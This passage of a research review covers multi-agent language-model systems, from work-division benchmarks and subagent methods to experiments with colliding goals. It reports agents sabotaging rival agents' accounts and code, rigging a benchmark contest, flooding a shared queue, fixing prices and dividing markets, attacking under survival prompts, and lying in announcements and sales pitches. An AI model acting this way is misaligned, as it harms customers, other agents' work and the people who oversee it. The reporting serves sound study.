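The rise from 28% for pairs in January to 51% in May doesn't reflect progress in the models alone, because the earlier agents could exchange messages but not code. In a separate CooperBench comparison on 50 tasks, pairs that could only send messages succeeded on 13, a single agent on 24, and pairs with a shared repository on 28. In another run on 50 tasks, the single agent did slightly better than the pairs with a repository, so only the low score for messaging alone is clearly more than noise.

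The advantage of a team with a lead over a single agent is also uncertain. With different software for running the agents, CooperBench (2026) measured 56% for one agent, 42% for two agents sharing a repository and 58% for a team with a lead. It judged the two-point difference between the team and the single agent to be within noise. Teams with a lead beat pairs without one in both sets of results.

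Agents building tightly coupled features may do better taking turns than working at the same time. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) reports results on 14 such tasks. Agents that took turns, with an agreed contract for what each would hand to the next, completed eight. One agent working alone completed five, agents working at the same time with contracts completed three, and agents working at the same time without contracts completed two. The sample is small, but the results fit Korf's account of serializable subgoals, which agents can achieve one after another but not necessarily at the same time.

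### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

CooperBench deliberately uses features that are hard to separate. To see how the type of task matters, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on six benchmarks. They tested 260 configurations of nine models and five arrangements, with the same tools and the same total budget for reasoning. Besides a single agent, the arrangements were:

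- independent agents, whose outputs the system joins without comparing them
- a central orchestrator that assigns the work and checks the results
- agents that debate with each other until they agree
- a hybrid with an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

The table gives the single agents' average success rate and how much it changed, in relative terms, with independent agents or an orchestrator.

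| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |

Averaged over all the benchmarks and team arrangements, the change was −0.3%, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and didn't cover any of it in enough depth.

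In the planning tasks, independent agents lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A team with an orchestrator gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Looking up the recipe took only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had a useful job. The three jobs didn't overlap, but explaining them used up budget that the team needed for planning.

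Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Of their findings, this one held up best under stricter statistical tests. If it continues to hold, better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks, though people may also assign harder tasks. CooperBench's teams with a lead did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 56% of the time, but CooperBench didn't hold the computing budget equal.

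Most results come from 50 to 100 tasks per configuration, but the results for software bugs and command-line work come from only 20, so small differences in those rows mean little.

### What a 17-fold error amplification means

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. Independent agents cannot have given 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the time on average and no team could fail even twice as often.

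The figures are for trace-level error amplification, which uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. On this scale, where a single agent is set at 1, debating agents scored 7.8 and the hybrid 5.1. Kim and colleagues attribute the differences to how the agents' work is checked. An orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, but nothing compares the outputs of independent agents.

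Task-level error amplification is simpler:

team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate.

Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time on average, 1.18 times the rate for a single agent. Agents with an orchestrator failed 53.7% of the time on average, almost the same as a single agent.

The trace-level figures also predict poorly which teams succeed. Kim and colleagues used them alongside other measures, such as efficiency, to predict success, and found that the trace-level measure had no significant effect on its own. They had also calculated only one value of this measure for each arrangement and applied it to all six benchmarks.

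The figures also don't show that a partition amplifies errors. The "independent" agents didn't talk to each other, but they often did the same work. Kim and colleagues report a redundancy of 0.48 for them, on a scale where 0 means no overlap, compared with 0.41 for teams with an orchestrator. The comparison therefore supports checking the parts more than it counts against separating them.

### Equal budgets for thinking

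Teams of agents often use more computation than single agents, which can make dividing the work look better than it is. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same limit on thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Their questions required several linked facts, such as a film's director, the director's birthplace, and that town's population.

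Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team's agents write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can leave out information from C but can't add any, so a single agent that used C perfectly would do at least as well as an agent that saw only the messages.

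Tran and Kiela tested five kinds of team with four models. In two of them, a planner divided the question into ordered steps or into roughly independent subtasks for agents to solve in parallel. In debates, two agents each answered the whole question and then criticised each other. The average accuracy was:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Debate | Ordered steps | Parallel subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
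| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% | 39.9% |

Teams outperformed the single agent only at 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, debate nearly caught up with the single agent, but the teams that divided the question remained behind. On these questions, debate, which makes two attempts at the whole problem, also had a higher average than both kinds of divided team at all six budgets tested.

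Real models use their context imperfectly, which can favour a team. Tran and Kiela replaced some of the words in the context with random ones. With 30% replaced, the single agent was more accurate than the team working in ordered steps, but with 70% replaced, the team was clearly better. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. Anchan and Sen's handoff-cost model describes a similar trade-off between a single agent's difficulty using its context and the information lost in each message.

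These results are consistent with the gains in financial analysis. The inequality assumes that the single agent starts with all the information the team has. The financial agents had to search for their information, and a team could search more widely. Tran and Kiela gave their agents no search tools. Their comparison also doesn't account for time, and parallel agents might finish sooner even if they are slightly less accurate.

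### Finding a safe place to cut

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide where to divide a task. They draw each step as a point, with an arrow from one step to a later one if the later step would go noticeably worse without the earlier one's result. An arrow is a bridge edge if removing it splits the drawing into two unconnected pieces.

Suppose an agent turns a sales file into a slide. It (1) opens the file, (2) removes duplicate rows, (3) calculates total sales, (4) writes a headline about the total, (5) designs a slide around the headline, and (6) checks the slide against the headline. Step 3 also uses the column names from step 1, so the drawing is:

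```
1 ──→ 2 ──→ 3 ══→ 4 ──→ 5 ──→ 6
└───────────↑     └───────────↑
```

The double arrow from step 3 to step 4 is the only bridge edge. Without it, nothing connects the first three steps to the last three. Removing the arrow from step 2 to step 3 wouldn't split the drawing, because step 1 would still connect them. One agent can therefore handle the sales figures and another the slide, as long as the first passes the total to the second.

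If step 6 also checks the slide against the original file, the drawing gains an arrow from step 1 to step 6, and removing the double arrow no longer splits the drawing. The task then has no bridge edges left, so by this rule a single agent should do all of it.

Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a bridge edge never increases the total amount of earlier work that agents must keep in context. If each step's result takes up one unit, a single agent carries 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units over the six steps. Two agents carry 3 units each, and the second also carries the first agent's total through its three steps, for 9 units altogether. The proof covers only the amount of work kept in context, not whether the result is correct. It also assumes that the complete drawing is available and that the first agent's total arrives intact.

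In practice, an agent has to guess where the bridge edges are before it has done the work. Yuan and colleagues built a system, SAIGE, that makes this guess as it goes along. When it predicts a bridge edge, it starts a subagent for the next part and waits for it to finish. This avoids interference between the two, but also gives up the speed of working in parallel. Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and three other team methods, using two models. The scores are out of 100:

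| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: one agent | Other teams | SAIGE | GPT-5.6 Luna: one agent | Other teams | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole program) | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
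| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

On the two coding benchmarks, the other teams always did worse than a single agent, and SAIGE roughly matched it. On research and everyday tasks, SAIGE did better than both the single agent and the other teams. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to coding tasks having fewer bridge edges. Their explanation is plausible but needs more evidence, because they published detailed drawings of only two runs, one from Terminal Bench and one from AgentIF-OneDay. Each drawing also depends on how the agent did the task, and another approach might have had different bridge edges.

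Yuan and colleagues checked how well SAIGE predicted bridge edges on AgentIF-OneDay, where tasks had 2.82 of them on average. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 0.66, where 1 means finding every bridge edge and predicting no false ones. The best of the other methods did about as well, so better prediction may explain only part of SAIGE's lead. Predicting false bridge edges seemed to do more harm than missing real ones, because a subagent could be left waiting for information that would never arrive.

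Leaving out a real dependency can also stall a team. In one Terminal Bench task, agents had to compile the game Doom for a simulated processor. The right settings depended on how the simulator organised its memory, but the division of the task left out this dependency. The agent building the game kept changing settings that weren't the problem, while the agent testing it kept rebuilding and rerunning it. They made no progress, although both had the same goal of getting the game to run.

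With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE's score on AgentIF-OneDay peaked at 71.8 with a limit of four agents and fell to 64.0 with a limit of six. The peak at four fits the average of 2.82 bridge edges, which would divide a task into three or four parts. Fixing the division before the work began lowered the four-agent score to 68.9. On Deep Research Bench II, where the tasks are more alike, fixing the division made almost no difference. An orchestrator may therefore be able to reuse one division for routine work, but for varied work it will probably need to revise the division as the agents discover dependencies.

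## Experiments in which language-model agents' goals or resources collide

Some experiments, unlike those benchmarks, give agents goals that they can't all achieve, or a resource too small for all of them, and record how the agents behave.

### One backend, three target languages

In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic had three copies of one Claude model each rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) in a different language. Each copy ran on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the backend was on a fourth. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model and based the design on behaviour it had seen in real deployments.

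All the models tested soon treated obstruction by other agents as deliberate and began to sabotage those agents. The agents, which had administrator rights on the shared machine, disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the agents responded to each other.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

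- force, where one agent locked the others out
- passivity, where all but one agent stopped taking part
- truce, where all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict
- unsettled, where the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

98% of episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then removed their sabotage, apologised, and asked a person to step in. With 120 episodes per model, these differences are too large to be due to chance.

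But the 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes, one agent first won by force and only later reversed the lockout. In several others, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent assigned Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the other two then gave up the codebase. This ended the conflict but left two of the three assignments undone, and only the agents had agreed to the contest.

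The experiment shows that colliding assignments can cause severe conflict. It doesn't measure how much of that conflict separate assignments would prevent, because the published design has no arm in which the agents had separate targets, such as three different backends. Separate targets would probably have prevented most of the sabotage, since no agent's success would have undone another's. It would also be useful to give all three agents the same backend and the same target language, to test whether sharing a program is enough to cause conflict or whether the agents must also have incompatible goals for it.

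Incompatible goals can also be hard to spot in advance. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a retailer with two agents, a stock agent that has to keep products available and a finance agent that has to reduce the money tied up in unsold goods. When the stock agent orders more, the finance agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, and the finance agent requires a manager's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and its profits. The agents conflict because both targets depend on the same orders, even though they sound like separate subgoals.

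### Separate jobs on one queue

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked the system 30 times a second to accept their jobs. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Asking more often helped the agent that did it and slowed only the others, so this could happen without any hostility between the agents.

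Dividing the queue into a fixed quota for each agent might have prevented the flood of requests, because extra requests would have gained an agent nothing, though it would have wasted some capacity. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model cooperates.

Anthropic attributes the flood to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so when one makes a bad decision, the others are likely to make it too. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, even though they could communicate.

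This suggests that a mixture of models would be safer, but Johnson found that mixing models made overload more likely when a shared resource was scarce. Johnson's agents didn't know the resource's capacity or how many others wanted it, which may explain the difference. A quota works whether or not the agents are alike.

### Separate profits in one market

Anthropic also had three to eight agents play a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the simplest version, the cheapest seller gets every customer, so rivals should keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost.

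Repeated play gives sellers a reason not to undercut. Suppose n sellers agree on a high price and split a total profit of π each round. One that undercuts slightly gets almost all of π for one round, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If a seller values each round's profit at δ times the profit of the round before, keeping the agreement is worth π/(n(1 − δ)). This is at least π when

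δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers can therefore sustain the agreement if δ is at least 0.67, but eight need 0.875.

When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. They still colluded when Anthropic removed all direct communication, matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

This result suggests that giving agents separate goals doesn't guarantee safety. Each agent had its own profit goal and controlled its own price, and none sabotaged another. A designer who checked only for conflict between agents would have judged the game a success, even though customers would have been better off if the sellers had competed.

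The agents shared a market, so the game doesn't refute the stricter claim, which also requires separate resources. But dividing the customers among the sellers would not have helped the customers, because each seller could then charge its own group a monopoly price without talking to the others. Competition authorities treat dividing up a market as a form of collusion, and one of Anthropic's agents proposed it in the first round, offering to "coordinate who covers which niches".

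Other pricing experiments support the result but show its limits. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), agents kept prices high even when the cheapest seller won the whole market. The outcome depended on how sellers deployed the agents as well as on the model and the prompt. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a patient agent with one instructed to maximise only its immediate profit. The patient agent settled at $1.65, well below the collusive price of $1.80. This fits the inequality, since an agent that ignores future profit has a δ of 0.

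### Vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives agents more freedom than a pricing game. Each agent runs a vending machine with its own stock and bank balance, but the machines share a location, so the agents compete for the same customers. They can also email each other, trade and send money. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the simulation in February 2026.

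In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to initiate price collusion. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference is only suggestive, because a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also interacted with other agents much more, which gave it more chances to collude.

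GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in July. According to TechFeed, they knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models. They finished with about $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200 respectively. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 to take their customers.

Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing products between sellers. Customers lost when the agents kept such agreements and gained, if only by a cent, when an agent broke one. Less conflict between the agents therefore didn't make the result safer for the people they dealt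 with.

### Scarcity

In the Gathering game, scarce apples made trained agents attack more often. The evidence that scarcity has this effect on language models is mixed.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side on a grid with no food. Each started with 20 units of energy, used at least one per step, and died when it ran out. The prompt gave no goal, but told the agents that they could share energy or kill another agent and take its energy. In a second version, the prompt also told each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the share of trials with an attack or with sharing:

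| Model | Attack | Share | Attack, "game" prompt | Share, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

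Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials per model and prompt. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct, but GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% when one sentence was added. An agent mainly following cues about what kind of story it was in would behave the same way.

The agents also began with separate stocks of energy. The attacks happened because the rules let one agent take another's energy, and making theft impossible would have stopped them. The attacks are therefore evidence about what happens when resources are divided but the division is not enforced.

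The trials didn't include an otherwise identical pair with plenty of food, so they can't show how much of the aggression scarcity caused. Studies that did vary resources disagree:

- In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where agents look for food, moderate scarcity encouraged coordination, while agents with abundant food were more aggressive and territorial.
- In *The Energy Society* (2026), halving the number of available jobs from 12 to 6 per round hurt the larger models, but the small ones stayed active throughout, and some did better than before.
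- In the simulated market of *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message. When other AI judges labelled the messages, the estimate fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 and was no longer statistically significant.

Scarcity may matter mainly when agents can take from each other and wouldn't produce more by cooperating. Two starving agents on an empty grid can only divide what they have, but agents that can search for food together may gain by coordinating.

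### The threat of elimination

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of competition more directly, by keeping the models and task fixed and changing the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discussed a question over several rounds. In the ordinary debate, they just worked on the question. In a second version, the researchers told them that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". A third version added a fair judge, an AI system that commented on the quality of each answer after every round.

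The table shows how accurate the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an AI grader's average score for aggressiveness, such as belittling an opponent:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Survival prompt | Survival prompt and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Correct answers | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Aggressiveness | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Research proposals | Factual accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
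| | Aggressiveness | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| Persuasive essays | Factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Aggressiveness | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.62 |

The survival prompt made the agents more aggressive and less accurate on all three tasks. They also exaggerated the merits of their own proposals much more. Their behaviour changed most where no answer was clearly right, perhaps because they couldn't win those arguments by being correct.

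All the agents had the same task in both versions, so overlap alone didn't cause the hostility. It rose when the agents had to compete for a single prize, as Lazear's theory of relative pay predicts. Changing the reward may therefore reduce hostility more than dividing the task would. However, the prompt combined a single winner with a threat of removal, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The agents could only argue, so it also isn't clear whether the same prompt would lead them to sabotage each other's files.

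The fair judge reduced aggression on every task but also halved the number of correct answers in the fact-finding task. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents agree too early and discouraged the guesses that a hard search needs.

### What agents know about each other

Designers sometimes limit what agents can see of each other's work. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar limit in a sustainability game. Twenty agents, all running gpt-5-mini, build up industry and armies, which use up a shared biosphere. Each can attack one neighbour per turn and seize its industry. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore the biosphere.

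In half of the 96 exploratory runs, groups could see their neighbours' resources. These groups made almost three times as many attacks as the others, but kept an average of 22.6% of the biosphere, compared with 3.5%. On average, 55% of agents survived in both conditions. Of the 48 runs without this information, 39 ended in extinction.

Hiding information was therefore associated with fewer attacks but a worse joint result. Part of the difference in attacks is probably because groups that could see their neighbours lasted longer and had more turns in which to attack. The researchers ran each combination of settings only once, so the totals are more reliable than any single comparison.

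In further runs, all of which gave agents information about their neighbours, agents could announce whom they planned to attack next. Announcements reduced the share of runs ending in extinction from 40% to 7%, though attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and fewer individual agents survived. Agents lied in 44% of announcements when they had no permission to lie and in 65% when they did, mostly by making empty threats or naming the wrong target, and rarely by promising peace and then attacking.

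When the biosphere was scarce, telling agents how much was left reduced attacks from 284 to 223 per run. When it was plentiful, the same information led them to use it less carefully, and they kept 57% of it instead of 73%. These results are tentative because each condition had five runs, but they are further evidence that scarcity doesn't always increase conflict.

### Whether the model or the setting explains the conflict

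Perhaps these agents fought because of their models' dispositions, and would have behaved badly under any division of work. If dispositions alone explained the conflict, changing the setting would have little effect on a given model's behavior, whereas different models would behave alike in the same setting if the setting alone explained it.

Models often differ greatly. Five of the eight models in the starvation trials never attacked under either prompt, while GPT-4o usually attacked under the default prompt. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce in a situation where Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly either settled the conflict by force or left it unresolved.

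Training can also change how a model behaves in the same setting. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced Claude's lying and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena to training on business tasks and on resisting adversarial agents. The misconduct disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs counted cartels in 4 of 12 other simulations, which suggests that the tendency to collude remained in some settings.

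The setting also strongly affects how often agents come into conflict. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) studied a security dilemma, in which each side may attack because it fears that the other will. At baseline, 65% of games ended in conflict. Letting the agents communicate reduced this to 42.5%, while setting a fixed end to the game raised it to 100%. The main results held when the researchers left out any one model, so no single aggressive model produced them.

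Agents built on very different models also behaved similarly when bidding against each other for contracts. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents built on six models competed for clients in 50 scenarios. With no mention of deception in their instructions, they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions, depending on the model. This similarity is consistent with the setting causing the false claims, but the study had no version without a rival, so some of the claims may reflect how these models write sales pitches.

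The migration experiment shows the influence of both the assignments and the model. Every model began with sabotage, which suggests that the colliding assignments prompted it, but the models differed greatly in how they ended the conflict. Separating the assignments would remove the reason to start. How much that helps probably depends on the model, since it could prevent a conflict lasting hours with Sonnet 4.6 but might prevent only a shorter one with Mythos 5. It also would not change a model's disposition, so a model that sabotages rivals may do so again wherever the designer has missed an overlap.

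## Large agent projects and incidents

Most of the experiments so far involved a handful of agents and jobs that took minutes or hours. In larger projects, dozens of agents may work for days, and the initial division of work may not suit the project later.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks in early 2026 writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The project cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. With no orchestrator, each agent worked in its own copy of the code, chose its next task, and sent finished changes to a shared repository.

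Carlini had each agent lock its task so that no other agent would choose it. An agent locked a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If a second agent tried to lock the same task, the version-control system rejected the attempt, and the second agent had to choose another task. The first agent removed the lock when it finished.

The locks gave each task one owner, but two tasks could still require changes to the same file. Merge conflicts were frequent, although Carlini reports that the agents could handle them.

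Dividing the work was easy while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. The agents then got stuck on the Linux kernel, because compiling it was a single task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

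Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the agents' share of the files. If it failed, compiling more of those files with GCC could narrow down the cause. Each agent could then fix different bugs in different files, because GCC stood in for everything the other agents hadn't fixed yet. Neary and colleagues similarly trained each robot alone with simulated teammates.

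This still left pairs of files that worked separately but failed when the agents' compiler handled both. Such bugs are harder to find. If each test gives the agents' compiler a random 10% of the files, a bug that needs only one file shows up in 10% of tests, but a bug that needs two particular files shows up in only about 1%. Repeatedly halving the set of suspect files also stops working, because each half passes once the two files are in different halves. Carlini had to add delta debugging, a systematic search for the smallest combination that fails.

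Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks on every change. One agent had the separate job of merging duplicate code, because the agents often rewrote functions that already existed. The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor. On x86 processors, it needs GCC to compile the code for one early stage of startup, because its own output for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32.

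The project shows that a large team of agents can work for two weeks with very little central control, as long as the tests keep supplying separate tasks. Carlini didn't give a single agent the same budget, so the project can't show how much the team gained from working in parallel. The kernel stall is more informative because the same agents made progress again after Carlini changed how the tests divided the problem.

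### Fixed and free searches for security flaws

Searching for security flaws is easier to divide than writing a compiler, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't break another agent's work. Anthropic compared two ways of organising such a search. In one, independent agents each examined an assigned section of code. In the other, 45 agents received the same prompt and could look anywhere in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings, and sent the findings to a separate agent that decided whether each flaw was real and new.

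With Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws and the coordinating agents found 266. The coordinating agents also used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of their flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. The rates are:

| Search | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, assigned areas | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
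| Coordinating agents, all areas | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Coordinating agents, flaws in the assigned areas only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |

The coordinating agents found flaws at three times the rate of the other group overall, but at only about one and a half times the rate in the areas that both groups searched, where Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable. The last row is also hard to interpret, because it counts all 27 million tokens against flaws in only part of the code. If the coordinating agents used half of the tokens on other areas, their rate in the assigned areas would again be 9.9.

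The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of coordination from that of the search area. The coordinating agents might have done better because they shared tools and specialised, or because the code outside the core directories had more flaws that were easy to find. Anthropic could separate these explanations by confining a coordinating group to the core directories, or by letting independent agents search everywhere.

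The result does show a drawback of leaving areas unassigned. The independent agents had separate assignments that didn't cover all the code, so more than 100 flaws were in places that none of them had to search. A designer could fix this by assigning the remaining areas too, without letting the agents coordinate.

The coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, or 57%. If they found the same share of all the flaws in the core directories, the 133 they found there would imply a total of roughly 233 (133/0.57). The two groups together found about 142. The true total is probably higher than 233, because both groups are likely to find the easiest flaws first. Running both kinds of search therefore seems better than choosing between them.

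### Games built by up to 80 agents

Anthropic also tested swarms on a project whose parts depend on each other. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a forum and a shared repository. To add work, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed set of changes that becomes part of the main code only when someone merges it.

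Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that agents merged and how much they shared files. For one agent and one file, code sharing is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is an average over its files, giving more weight to files in which it wrote a larger proportion of the code. For example, an agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another has a score of

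(1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8)/(1 + 0.2) = 0.13.

A score of 0 means that the agent never worked on a file with anyone else.

Agents built on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, especially in large groups. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and left most of them open. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Agents built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate while working on the same files relatively often.

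Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview therefore came close to partitioning the work without anyone assigning them files. This avoided merge conflicts, but every model's games were bad, with confusing interfaces and speeds unsuited to human players. That includes the games by Sonnet 5, which shared files, so the experiment doesn't show that either approach leads to a better product. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, which dividing the work differently would not fix.

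Assigning roles didn't help much, either in groups told to form teams for programming, artistic direction and testing or in groups where a chief executive assigned all the work. In CooperBench, by contrast, pairs with a lead did better than pairs without one, but that lead had to combine just two small features and could run tests for both.

Agents that choose their own subgoals may choose the same ones. In an early version of the experiment, 30 copies of one model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of development) with the same name. Anthropic asked each agent in another group to make something impressive. Although these agents could talk to each other throughout, over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light). Copies of one model may therefore need locks or explicit assignments more than people do.

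### Merge conflicts in AI-written changes

In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) measured how often AI-written changes conflict in public code repositories. They started with 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents and kept the 142,652 that nobody had merged. They were able to simulate merges for 107,026 of these and found textual conflicts in 29,609 (27.67%).

The conflict rate varied from about 15% for GitHub Copilot to 32% for OpenAI Codex, and a conflicting pull request had conflicts in a median of two files. The rate also rose with the size of the change, from about 10% for the smallest pull requests, which typically changed two lines, to almost 30% for those that changed around 25 lines, before levelling off at 32% to 33% for medium-sized ones. Small assignments may therefore reduce conflicts, although these differences may also arise because people use different agents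 and sizes of change for different kinds of work.

The 28% conflict rate applies only to unmerged pull requests, not to all AI-written changes. Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged pull requests because any conflicts in them had already been resolved, and a conflict may be one reason a pull request stays unmerged. They compared each change with the project's main code, so it could have conflicted with a person's work or another agent's. They also had no comparable set of changes written by people.

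Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, looked directly at conflicts between agents. They used a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests, from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79% were open at the same time as another AI-written pull request in the same repository. Xu and colleagues chose one such pair from each of 747 repositories, so that a few very active projects wouldn't dominate the results, and tried to merge the two changes:

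| Authors of the two changes | Pairs tested | Pairs with textual conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Same coding agent | 601 | 19.8% |
| Different coding agents | 115 | 41.7% |

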